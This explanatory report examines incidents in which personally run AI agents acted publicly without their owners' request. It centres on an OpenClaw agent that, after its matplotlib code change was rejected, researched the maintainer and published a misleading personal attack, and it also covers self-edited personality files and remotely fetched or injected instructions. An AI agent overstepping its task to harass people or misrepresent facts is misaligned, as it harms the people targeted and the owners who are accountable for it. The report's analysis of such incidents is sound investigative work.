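# Incidents in which individually run AI agents acted publicly against their owners' intent

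## Personal agents and what counts as acting against the owner's intent

A personal agent is a program that one person, its owner, sets up for their own purposes and can stop. It runs a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop with tools, a memory and online accounts. Owners use agents to sort email, keep calendars, write code and haggle over second-hand goods, and many leave them running day and night. Since late 2025, some of these agents have done things to other people that their owners say they never asked for. In February 2026, for instance, one published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts.

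Many of the agents in such cases ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, lists its earlier names as WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) wrote on 30 January 2026 that the program was two months old and already had more than 114,000 stars from users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Large companies have since launched similar products. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* describes Meta's Muse, released in September 2026, and OpenAI's "dots", which followed soon after.

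### How a personal agent works

A language model on its own only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. When the model outputs a request to open a web page or send a message, the software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model takes into account in its next output. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle for the company's own models. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* also describes a stage before the model runs, in which the software assembles the model's input, and one at the end, in which it saves what happened. OpenClaw's Gateway, a component that runs continuously on the owner's computer or a rented server, connects the model to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services. The owner can choose a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or several other companies, so two agents with identical instructions may behave differently.

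The model retains nothing between sessions, so continuity comes from plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the main ones. SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions. Both enter the model's input in every session. Dated daily notes and a longer-lived file, MEMORY.md, hold the agent's records of its work. Owner and agent can both edit these files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which ships with the program, contains the line "This file is yours to evolve". It also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, but the user is told only if the model follows it.

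An owner's written instructions do not always reach the model. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md only in private conversations with the owner, so a rule saved there is missing when the agent speaks in a group chat. The program also truncates any instruction file longer than 20,000 characters, unless the owner raises the limit. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software summarizes it. This step, known as context compaction, can drop instructions.

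Agents also work when nobody messages them. OpenClaw starts a scheduled run, called a heartbeat, every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software sends a fixed prompt in place of a user message, at any hour unless the owner restricts the times. Owners can also schedule their own jobs, and OpenClaw's *Automations* describes other triggers, such as a new email in Gmail or a signal from another program.

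OpenClaw has made its heartbeat, the scheduled call to the model, less active by default. The current default prompt instructs the agent to stay silent when nothing needs attention, and OpenClaw describes anything more active as opt-in. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* had a section titled "Heartbeats - Be Proactive", which instructed the agent not to answer every heartbeat with a bare acknowledgement and let it edit its own list of periodic tasks. That list was empty in OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, and the program skipped the scheduled calls until the owner or the agent added a task.

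An agent needs an account to reach other people. The owner usually connects one, such as an email address, a GitHub login or a marketplace profile, but some agents set up their own. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* reports that when agents at Northeastern University needed email, they installed the software for it and started sending messages, although nobody had told them how. On the owner's computer, the agent has the same rights as the user who installed it. *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes OpenClaw's default settings as permissive.

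OpenClaw's default files address public actions. The current *AGENTS.md template* allows the agent to do anything the user requested, including sending emails and posting publicly, but lists unrequested public or outbound actions under "Ask first". An earlier version listed all emails, tweets and public posts there, and an earlier *SOUL.md template* called for care with "emails, tweets, anything public". Posting without prior consent therefore used to break a rule whatever the owner had asked for, but now the model has to decide whether a loose instruction from last week counts as a request. Owners can also rewrite the files, so only the owner's own copy shows which rule an agent had.

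Either way, the rule is only text in the model's input. IMDA warns that such written instructions "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'" and recommends an approval step, where the software itself blocks an action until a human consents. In OpenClaw, for example, an owner can save money by leaving the workspace files out of heartbeat runs, but this also removes the instruction to ask first from those runs.

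### From trigger to discovery

The incidents share a chain of five steps:

1. A trigger sets the agent working.
2. The agent runs under the instructions in force at that moment.
3. The model chooses an action.
4. An account carries the act to outsiders.
5. The owner finds out.

An invented example shows how this can happen overnight without a message from a human. Marta belongs to a gardening forum. She has given her agent the password to her account and added "Keep up with my threads" to its scheduled tasks. Some weeks ago she shortened AGENTS.md and deleted the part about asking first. At 2:30 in the morning the scheduler sends its prompt. The software assembles the model's input, which includes the task, what remains of AGENTS.md and a personality file with the instruction to be resourceful before asking. The model requests the forum page and the software returns it. In one of Marta's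 threads, a stranger has asked which tomato variety ripens in a cool summer. The model could leave Marta a note for the morning, but it outputs a request to post a reply, and a minute later the software posts sensible advice under her name. OpenClaw's default instructions are for the agent to stay quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent, so Marta gets no message and learns of the post at breakfast, when the stranger thanks her.

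No part of the program malfunctioned. The same steps could have produced a much worse result if the thread had contained a quarrel instead of a question about tomatoes.

Willison described a real arrangement close to Marta's. Agents join Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, through a "skill", a set of instructions that an owner can send in one message. Following the skill, the agent adds a task to its heartbeat list to fetch a page from moltbook.com and follow the instructions there if four hours have passed since its last visit. The agent can then keep visiting and posting without further instructions from its owner. Willison worried that whoever controls the site, or breaks into it, also controls what the agents do next.

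So an agent may be following instructions that its owner never wrote or saw. IMDA names two other ways this can happen: OpenClaw may accept instructions from any participant in a shared chat channel, and a hostile email or web page can plant text in the agent's memory that takes effect in a later session. An investigator who reads only the owner's messages to the agent will miss these instructions.

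### Which cases count

A case is within scope if one individual runs the agent, the agent's action reaches people other than the owner, and the owner did not request that action.

A person runs an agent if they set it up and can stop it. The hardware can belong to someone else, so an agent on Meta's or OpenAI's servers qualifies as long as it works for one person. Security breaches by AI laboratories' own test agents do not qualify, even when the agents escaped a test and got into a real company's computers. In those cases a company runs the agents and its staff design the exercise, often with an attack as the assigned task. No single person's wishes determine what the agents should have done, and the main thing to explain is why the laboratory failed to confine them. These breaches may well be more serious than anything a private person's agent has done, but they are weak evidence of what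 happens when someone connects an agent to a personal mailbox and leaves it running overnight.

An act counts here only if it reaches people other than the owner, which excludes some striking stories. *Agents Unleashed* mentions a user who said that his agent had registered a phone number on its own, connected itself to a voice service and waited until morning to call him. If true, the agent did this without being asked, but the call reached only its owner. Cases in which an agent deletes its owner's files are excluded for the same reason, and are useful only for showing how a limit failed.

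It is harder to settle whether the owner requested an act, because people give agents orders that stay in force. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes how to grant an agent "permanent operating authority" over a programme of work, such as compiling and sending a report every Friday. The owner has requested that report even in a week when they have forgotten about it. An instruction to answer comments is looser. It covers ordinary answers, but it would be a stretch to say that the owner had requested a threat. An act counts as requested if the owner asked for it or for acts plainly of the same kind.

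### Three senses of "against the owner's intent"

Owners say "I never wanted that" about quite different situations, and the tomato post could illustrate each one with a small change to Marta's files.

If AGENTS.md had still contained the rule about asking before any public post, the agent would have *broken an explicit prohibition*. This is the clearest sense of acting against the owner's intent, and the easiest to check if the file survives. A rule that came with the software also counts, because the model receives the same words whoever wrote them. But a default that Marta never read is weaker evidence of what she wanted than a line she typed herself.

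Suppose instead that her task had read "Summarise new replies for me", with no rule about posting anywhere. The post would then have *gone beyond the task*, because she had neither asked for it nor forbidden it. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the agent overstepped, because they read the short instruction differently.

Finally, suppose the task had read "Answer people in my threads", and that Marta disliked the answer when she saw it. The act *fitted the instructions and she disowned it afterwards*. Her intent was real, but she had not put it into words and may not have formed it until she read the post. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* compares an agent like this to a trustee, who has standing authority, uses discretion and is accountable to people who may never have authorised the relationship. On that view,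 an owner who hands over discretion cannot easily treat each unwelcome use of it as a malfunction. The owner can reply that nobody can list in advance everything an agent should refrain from, and that a human assistant with the same brief would have known better. Both arguments have force, but a disowned act should not be mistaken for a broken prohibition, because the remedies differ. An owner whose prohibition failed needs to add an approval step, while one who gave a vague instruction should start by improving it.

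### Grades of evidence

Whether an agent acted against its owner's intent depends almost entirely on what the owner told it and when, which outsiders can rarely see. This report therefore sorts claims into four grades by the strength of their evidence.

| Grade | What it consists of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public log | A record that outsiders can inspect, such as the timestamps on GitHub | Whether the agent or a person acted through the account, and on what instructions |
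| Owner's account with artefacts | The owner's story together with files that bear on it: prompts, the personality file, session transcripts | Whether the owner selected or altered the files |
| Owner's account alone | A post, an interview or an apology without files | Whether the instructions were as the owner remembers or presents them |
| Second-hand report | A retelling by a journalist, researcher or commentator who was not there | Everything the original account left open, plus errors in the retelling |

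Each grade applies to a single claim, and one case often contains several. The forum's timestamp would prove that a post went out under Marta's name at 2:31, but not that she was asleep, because a reply she typed herself would leave the same record. Ruling that out would require the session transcript, which OpenClaw stores on the machine that runs the agent. If the version-control program Git is installed, OpenClaw also sets up each new workspace to track changes, so edits to SOUL.md can leave a dated history, provided that somebody commits them. OpenClaw's running logs are easier to lose because, as IMDA points out, they go by default to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart.

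Owners also have motives for misreporting what their agents did. An owner whose account has insulted a stranger benefits from blaming the software, while one with an audience benefits from making the agent sound more independent than it was. The story of the morning phone call, for example, is supported only by the user's word.

Agents' explanations of their own actions can also mislead, because a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true. According to its introduction on the lab's website, Mira, one of the agents at Bau Lab, sent unsolicited emails to everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. Bau Lab notes that the agents "or their collaborators" wrote these introductions. The account may be accurate, and the recipients could confirm it from their inboxes, but without those emails or a statement from the owner, it is no stronger evidence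 than a second-hand report.

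## The attack on a matplotlib maintainer, step by step

Nearly everything in the matplotlib case happened in public, so it is better documented than Mira's emails or the morning phone call. The agent published its code, comments and blog posts on GitHub under the name MJ Rathbun, and the project's volunteer maintainers replied there. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a detailed chronology last edited on 13 February, dates the creation of the agent's account, crabby-rathbun, to 18:02 UTC on 31 January 2026. The chronology contains errors, such as crediting a sentence of Willison's to someone else, so it is weaker evidence than the posts and logs it links to.

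According to its profile, the account searched scientific software for small bugs to fix. It had made working copies of 26 projects, mostly in computational chemistry and scientific Python. Its blog started on 8 February and had 26 posts by the 12th. The account's name probably refers to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who described more than a thousand species of crustaceans, which would fit OpenClaw's lobster theme.

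### The pull request

The agent submitted pull request 31132, a proposed code change that matplotlib's maintainers could accept or reject. It responded to issue 31130, an entry in the project's public list of problems and tasks. The issue proposed a faster replacement for np.column_stack, a function from NumPy, the library that matplotlib uses for numerical tables.

The function turns lists into the columns of a table. In an example from NumPy's documentation, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) become a table with the rows (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). The replacement, np.vstack().T, makes the same table in two steps. First np.vstack stacks the lists as two rows of three numbers, and then .T swaps rows and columns. This is faster because the computer copies each list into memory in one block, as 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, and .T only changes the order in which the program reads the numbers. To build the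 table directly, the computer has to interleave the lists and write 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4.

The agent claimed a 36% speedup, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. That figure is correct if "speedup" means a cut in running time; measured in calls per second, the gain is about 57%. The change saves only 7.45 microseconds per call, so a program would have to run the line about 134,000 times to save one second.

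According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent first wrote a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and submitted the result without testing it. The project's automated build failed almost immediately because some of those uses joined a list to a table, which np.vstack cannot do. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the build passed. A later post mentions only three places, in lines.py, path.py and patches.py.

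In the same post, the agent described what it had learned about when the swap is safe, and wrongly included the case where both inputs are already tables. np.column_stack puts tables side by side, so two tables of 19 rows and 3 columns become one table of 19 rows and 6 columns. The replacement would produce 3 rows and 38 columns. This mistake may never have reached the submitted code, which passed the build. Still, matplotlib required the involvement of a person who understood the change, and such a person could have caught the mistake.

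### Why Shambaugh closed it

Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer who closed the pull request, wrote that he did so because the contributor's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the discussion under issue 31130 had reserved the task for humans.

The issue was labeled "Good first issue", which marks easy tasks for newcomers. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found the improvement himself and had spent longer describing and benchmarking it than he would have spent writing the code. He left the coding to someone else because maintainers use such tasks to teach beginners how to contribute. He considers that effort wasted on an agent that may be gone next week.

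Matplotlib also had a broader rule requiring a human in the loop for any new code, someone who could show that they understood the changes. The project had introduced it in response to a surge of low-quality contributions made with coding agents, according to the opening of Shambaugh's first post, which Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* preserves. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, told the agent that the project expected the person running it to review its code. According to Hoodline's (2026) summary, the contribution guide also warns against submitting raw model output and notes that maintainers can ban automated accounts.

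Shambaugh therefore had no need to judge the code, and nobody did so before he closed the request. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile, and too dependent on the machine, to be worth having. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too, which is fair, since the project had been offering the task to beginners. The reader also argued that a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the whole quarrel, but the maintainers had not yet worked out those grounds when Shambaugh closed the request. Matt wrote in *Misaligned PRs*, a blog post from the WordPress community, that he would probably have accepted it.

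Reporters give different days for these events. Edwards and Orland placed the pull request on a Monday, which would be 9 February, in *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, an Ars Technica article that the site later withdrew. Mossdorf placed the request's closure on Wednesday the 11th in *WTF*, a report for the German news site heise. On the agent's blog, the post about waiting for a review is dated Tuesday and the attack is dated Wednesday, so Shambaugh probably closed the request late on Tuesday or early on Wednesday.

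### The attack post

Longterm Wiki estimates that the agent published its attack 30 to 40 minutes after the closure. The post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", ran to about 1,100 words. The agent soon described how it had produced the post. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists two commands under the comment "Research the target". The first fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile, and the second searched for the issues and pull requests he had opened at matplotlib. Another command, under the comment "Check PR details", retrieved the record of the agent's own rejected pull request. GitHub does not publish who looks up what, so the only evidence for these searches is the agent's own account, although the attack did contain the kind of material they would return.

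The agent found at least seven performance improvements by Shambaugh that matplotlib had accepted, and cited them as evidence of hypocrisy. It complained that the project had merged his 25% speedup but closed the agent's 36% one. The agent also looked beyond GitHub, and used what it found about his personal life to argue that he was "better than this". According to Longterm Wiki, the attack mentioned his blog and his hobby projects, including computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device.

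The agent claimed that the closure happened because Shambaugh felt threatened by AI, was insecure and wanted to protect his territory. Nothing in the public exchange supports this. The history of the issue suggests otherwise, because Shambaugh had found the improvement and benchmarked it, then left it for a stranger to claim, which someone protecting his territory is unlikely to have done.

The post was also misleading about the facts. Its opening lines, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, said the closure happened because Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The rule was the project's, and it allowed code written with AI as long as a human understood and vouched for it. When the agent quoted his closing comment in its next post, it left out the reference to the discussion that explained why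 the task was reserved. The opening lines also stressed that the code had not broken anything. That may have been true of the final version, but the first had failed the build, as the agent's own blog had recorded. Shambaugh also complained of "hallucinated details", but he later told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the untrue parts were not materially defamatory and that he did not consider the post libellous.

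The agent then commented on the closed pull request, addressing Shambaugh by name, linking to the article and telling him, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The first version had a faulty link, so the agent deleted it and posted a corrected one. By 13 February the comment had 245 thumbs-down reactions, 7 thumbs-up and 59 laughs.

In *Two Hours of War*, the agent described the attack under the heading "Counterattack" and listed among its lessons that research can serve as a weapon. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and collect more incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". By its own count, all this had taken two hours from when it submitted the code. If both that count and the wiki's estimate are right, the pull request had been open for at most an hour and a half.

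### The replies and the apology

Jess Klymak, another matplotlib maintainer, wrote in the thread, "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." Shambaugh gave a longer and gentler reply. He explained again why the project reserves some issues for newcomers, and wrote that it had to weigh speed against other goals, such as limiting the burden on reviewers and maintaining trust and a healthy community. He said contributors who disagreed with a decision should first ask for an explanation. Such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how this unprecedented situation would develop. He also wrote that whoever had deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct, whether or not that person had directed the post.

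The agent apologised the same day, both in the thread and in a new blog post. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the text. The agent admitted that it had crossed a line and that its response had been "personal and unfair". It promised to read projects' policies before contributing and to focus on the work in future. The lessons it listed closely follow Shambaugh's reply, which had named review burden, trust and community health and recommended asking for clarification. The agent gave review burden, community goals and trust as the reasons maintainers set limits, and it also recommended asking for clarification. A model with his comment in its input could write such an apology without any lasting change in how it treats maintainers.

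The apology did not correct the claims about Shambaugh's motives or promise to take the article down. The original post seems to have stayed online. Hoodline found the apology and related posts still on the agent's site, and Shambaugh kept linking to the attack at its original address in the following weeks. The wiki's chronology lists the post as later "removed or renamed", but this appears to be a mistake. A reader who arrived from a search engine or a shared link could read the accusation without seeing the apology.

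On 12 February, Willison (2026) wrote that the agent still seemed to be "running riot" across a whole set of open-source projects and blogging about it. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh published the account's GitHub activity, which ran day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in, so the account stayed active for roughly 51 hours afterwards. Shambaugh reported that it was still submitting code to other projects the following week.

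How those projects responded is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki reports that PySCF, a chemistry package, flagged the account and that one of its maintainers suggested blocking it. But the wiki supports this with a quotation from *Two Hours of War* that does not appear in that post, so the claim needs checking against PySCF's own pages. In *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, Larson (2026), an outside developer, called the episode a new type of harassment and blamed the users of generative AI for ignoring a clearly published policy. Judging from the agent's website, he thought the attack had come within four days of its deployment. The agent's account was already eleven days old by then, though its blog was newer.

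At matplotlib, the thread passed 180 comments before the maintainers locked it on 12 February.

### Readers and the press

Shambaugh published his own account within a day or so of the attack. The story rose to the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where two threads drew about 1,500 comments in total. On 13 February, speculators launched at least two cryptocurrency tokens in the agent's name. Nothing connects the tokens to the agent's owner, and the agent had been closing cryptocurrency messages on its GitHub pages as spam.

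The attack persuaded many people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. People who had read his account or the whole GitHub thread were less likely to agree with it. These are his impressions of comments about himself, not survey results, but they fit the reactions in the thread, where readers had the full exchange in front of them and thumbs-down outnumbered thumbs-up by 35 to 1. People who follow a matplotlib thread are also more likely to sympathise with its maintainers, which could also explain those reactions.

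Ars Technica then published an article by Edwards and Orland that attributed to Shambaugh several sentences he had never written. He guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up because it could not read his blog, which blocks AI programs. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations came from an AI tool. Its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. The withdrawal notice cited only the site's standards, and some readers had taken it to mean that the problem was in the facts of the wider story rather than in the site's coverage.

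Shambaugh told Weiss in March that he had never been afraid, because he knew there was no unhinged person behind the angry post. He also said he was more enthusiastic about volunteering than before. He worried that strangers might believe the post, and that someone could use the same tools against many people at once. He was unusually well prepared. He had followed OpenClaw's spread, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files and could spend hours that day writing a reply. A maintainer without that knowledge or time might have been harmed much more.

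Nobody had claimed the agent by this point. Shambaugh publicly asked its owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. Someone eventually did, as he reported in a fourth post, which Longterm Wiki preserves. That person had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

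## What caused the matplotlib attack

MJ Rathbun's anonymous owner published a statement on the agent's blog in mid-February 2026. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software, and denied ordering the attack. They also shared the agent's personality file, which Shambaugh reprinted in full. If the statement is true, the attack had three causes: the personality file was combative, the owner had told the agent to blog often and to answer people without asking first, and nobody read the post before it was published.

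### The personality file

MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md differs from the default that OpenClaw now ships in these places:

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | "You're becoming someone" | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | Have them, and feel free to disagree | Have "strong" ones, and stop hedging |
| Opposition | Nothing | "Don't stand down"; push back; let nobody "bully or intimidate you" |
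| Criticism | Nothing | "Call things out", with charm but "no sugarcoating" |
| Free speech | Nothing | "Champion Free Speech" and always support the First Amendment |
| Public actions | Check before any that nobody asked for | Nothing |
| Access to the owner's life | "Remember you're a guest" | Nothing |
| Limits | Keep private things private, send no half-baked replies, speak as yourself in group chats | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |

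The owner probably started from the older default, which included an instruction to be careful with public actions that another OpenClaw copy still has. MJ Rathbun's file doesn't mention public actions.

The line about not standing down applies only if the agent is right, and here the agent was wrong. It had a real benchmark result but misread the reason for the rejection. Nothing in the file told it to check its reading of a dispute before pushing back, and the mention of bullying may have made it more likely to treat a refusal as an injustice. The free-speech theme returned in *The Complexity of Community* (Rathbun, 2026), which the agent posted four days after the attack. Someone's bot had proposed deleting the attack posts because they broke the terms of OpenRouter, a service the agent used to reach its models. The agent thought it would probably accept the deletion, but asked whether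 that meant "letting gatekeepers win by silencing criticism".

Any effect of the "God" line is harder to trace. The blogger Theahura, whom Shambaugh quotes, suspected that this line and the one on free speech had set the agent off, but called the file as a whole very tame. Shambaugh was also struck by how ordinary it was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, a contrived prompt that gets around its safety training, and this file has none. It even contains a rule against being an asshole and a preference for "charm over cruelty", so the owner could say that the agent broke an explicit prohibition. But that rule works only if the model classifies its own output as nasty, and the agent framed the attack as a complaint about prejudice. A rule to ask before publishing would not have depended on that judgement.

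The owner could not say when two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added to the file or changed. They said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, the discussion site for agents. Since the file invites the agent to edit it, the agent may have written those lines itself.

Much of the rest comes from a ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, which owners can paste into a conversation to make the agent rewrite its own file. Six of MJ Rathbun's lines follow that prompt almost word for word: those on answering directly, strong opinions, brevity, humour, calling things out and swearing. The prompt's "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so" became "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so" in the file. The brevity line changed in the same way, from "what I get" to "what you get". In both lines "you" now means the owner, while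 in most of the file it means the agent. It looks as if a model rewrote its owner's requests as its own promises. The prompt also tells the agent to delete every rule that sounds corporate, which could explain why the default file's cautions disappeared.

The guide has no date, so the prompt could be newer than the file. If it is, both probably drew on a common source. But if the owner did paste the prompt in, the agent made these edits on request, so they aren't evidence that its personality drifted.

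The prompt contains nothing about standing down, free speech or gods, so the lines on those subjects look more like a person's work. "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" also contain mistakes that language models seldom make. In the copy that Shambaugh printed, only the line beginning "Don't stand down" has curly apostrophes rather than straight ones. Shambaugh noticed that the owner's statement also has curly apostrophes, while the agent's blog posts have straight ones, and concluded that the owner had written the statement in a word processor. By that reasoning, the owner probably typed or pasted in the line about standing down too. The apostrophes are weak evidence, because copying can change them and the owner used several models, which may not all punctuate alike.

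### The standing instructions

The owner gave the agent the broad task of finding bugs in scientific open-source projects, fixing them and submitting the fixes. They told it to set up scheduled runs for almost everything and to manage these itself. In those runs, it used GitHub's command-line program to look for mentions of its account, find new projects, submit code and respond to issues. They also told it to build a website and blog frequently about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages.

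The owner's messages were mostly five to ten words long and included "what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

These orders explain how a closed pull request could lead to a blog post without any new message from the owner. On a scheduled run, the agent would find Shambaugh's comment. The model's input would then contain the comment, the personality file and whatever the agent had saved of its orders to document its dealings and answer for itself. A public post about the rejection would be routine under those orders, and the agent had been publishing several posts a day. In *The Complexity of Community*, the agent describes checking its open pull requests every 30 minutes, which would fit the estimated 30 to 40 minutes between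 the closure and the attack. However, it presents the check as new, so the timing on the day of the attack may have been different.

The owner had asked for a post about the matplotlib rejection, or at least for posts of that kind, but not for research into a volunteer's history and character. The instructions made some post likely but left its tone and target open, so the personality file matters most here.

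Ordering the agent to keep reflecting on its work may also have prolonged the dispute. Four days after its apology, the agent was still writing about "real discrimination" at matplotlib. It described the attack posts as "written in anger" and "emotionally satisfying". Like any model's account of itself, these phrases are weak evidence of why the agent wrote the posts.

### No review before publication

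The only first-hand account of what the owner did is their own statement, in which they said they did not review the attack before it appeared. As Shambaugh reproduces the statement, the sentence before that denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is almost certainly missing, because the sentence stands between two denials.

If the agent told its owner about comments on its pull requests, it was already doing some of what OpenClaw's default files require, and the owner told it to stop. Shambaugh's post does not reproduce the agent's AGENTS.md, which by default contains a rule about asking before posting publicly. Even if that rule was still there, the owner had also given the model a more recent and more specific instruction.

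The owner took precautions to protect themselves, but none of these protected the people the agent wrote about. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to the owner's files, and used its own accounts so that it could not leak personal data. The owner also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This switching makes the attack harder to explain, because in the statement as Shambaugh quotes it, the owner does not say which model wrote the attack.

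Two readers of Shambaugh's blog who were building their own agent software argued that the agent's only safety layer was text that the model could disregard. One wrote that his program would have held the attack as a draft until the owner approved it. He has a product to promote, but his point is sound. Reviewing the drafts would also have been manageable, since at the usual pace of the agent's blog the owner would have had about five a day to read, apart from comments and code. But this owner, who replied "dont ask me", might well have approved them unread.

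### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh considered three explanations and set out the evidence for each. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These figures are one person's judgement.

Shambaugh pointed to the record on GitHub as evidence that the agent acted alone. The blog and the account's earlier activity predated the dispute, and all the agent's actions went through the command-line program. Shambaugh had plotted the account's activity around the attack, using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, and it continued at regular intervals for 59 hours. The research and the posts of about 1,000 words also came too quickly for a person working by hand. The posts contained factual errors and had marks of machine-written prose,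 such as bold type and short lead-in questions. The owner's statement, by contrast, rambles and has spelling mistakes.

All this is good evidence that a model wrote the attack, but it does little to show whether a person told it to. An agent ordered to retaliate would also work through the night, make the same errors and type the same straight apostrophes. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the times of day when the agent was active, but because it often responded to other people, he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

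Only a few of Shambaugh's points bear on whether the owner directed the attack. The owner denied directing it. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be unlikely to arrange, and there was little reason to expect that the post would spread. The agent also commented on GitHub that its owner had told it to work things out with maintainers and not "waste tokens arguing" only after the incident. But in the same comment the agent claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying on the comment. The owner recalled the guidance differently, saying that when the agent reported the negative feedback, their whole reply was "you should act more professional".

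Shambaugh also thought that the attack post would have come down after the apology if the owner had been present. This point is weak, because the owner admits discussing the reaction with the agent. The post stayed up even though the owner was present at least some of the time.

The case for a directed attack rests mainly on how little anyone can verify. The owner is anonymous and could have invented the statement, the personality file or both. They could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and their statement showed that they could publish on its blog. They may have wanted attention, or wanted the agent to look more independent than it was. They came forward only after six days, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh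 mentions the cryptocurrency token in the agent's name as a possible motive, but thinks outsiders probably created it.

He gave the last 5% to a human who wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it by hand. Nothing like this attack had happened before, and he cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots. He was unsure whether that figure counted people who merely prompted their agents. Another reader, Évelyne, thought the attack differed too much in tone from the rest of the blog, and suspected that the owner was role-playing as the agent and had taken the rejection personally. The 59 hours are strong evidence against a person at a keyboard, but hardly any evidence against an owner who stepped in once with a prompt.

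The 75% covers two possibilities to which Shambaugh did not give separate odds: the owner wrote a combative file, or the file became combative as the agent edited it. As evidence that the owner wrote it, he cited the spelling mistakes and the owner's incentive to play down their own role. The file also includes an instruction for the agent to report any change to its user, so the owner should have heard about edits. As evidence that the agent's edits made it combative, he cited the file's invitation to edit it, the owner's claim of minimal supervision and the many lines in the style of a language model. His best guess was that the owner wrote several lines, the agent added others and the owner supervised it loosely.

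The ready-made prompt accounts for most of the lines that look machine-written, which makes it more likely that the owner put them there. OpenClaw agents can drift in the way Shambaugh describes, but they don't always. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, the owner found that their agent had left most of its SOUL.md unchanged and added only a short section on what it had learned.

Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters little, because if an agent can end up with such a configuration by accident, someone else can easily write it on purpose. That is true for a target, but an owner needs to know what happened to decide whether to rewrite the file, lock it against edits or stop giving careless orders.

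### Records that could settle it

The transcript of the session in which the agent wrote the attack would be the most useful record. It should show what started the session, whether the owner sent a message between the closure and the post, and which model the agent used. If no such session existed, the case that a human posed as an agent would be much stronger. The transcript may still exist on the machine that ran the agent, though the owner could edit it before release and would have a reason to.

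The history of the personality file would show whether it was written that way deliberately or drifted. Shambaugh asked for that history before the owner came forward. A Git history, if one exists, would date each version but not show who made each edit. To attribute an edit to the model, an investigator would have to match it with a transcript that shows the model issuing it.

Records held by others would be harder to fake. Each request to a model contains the personality file and recent messages, so a company that kept the request from the minute of the attack could confirm both. The owner had spread the work over several companies, but if the agent's remarks about OpenRouter are correct, many of the requests passed through that service. The messaging app would also have the times of the owner's messages.

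Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to post a unique key on one of its accounts. Publishing on the agent's blog is similar proof of control, but it doesn't prove that the story told there is true.

### An agent blocked from Wikipedia

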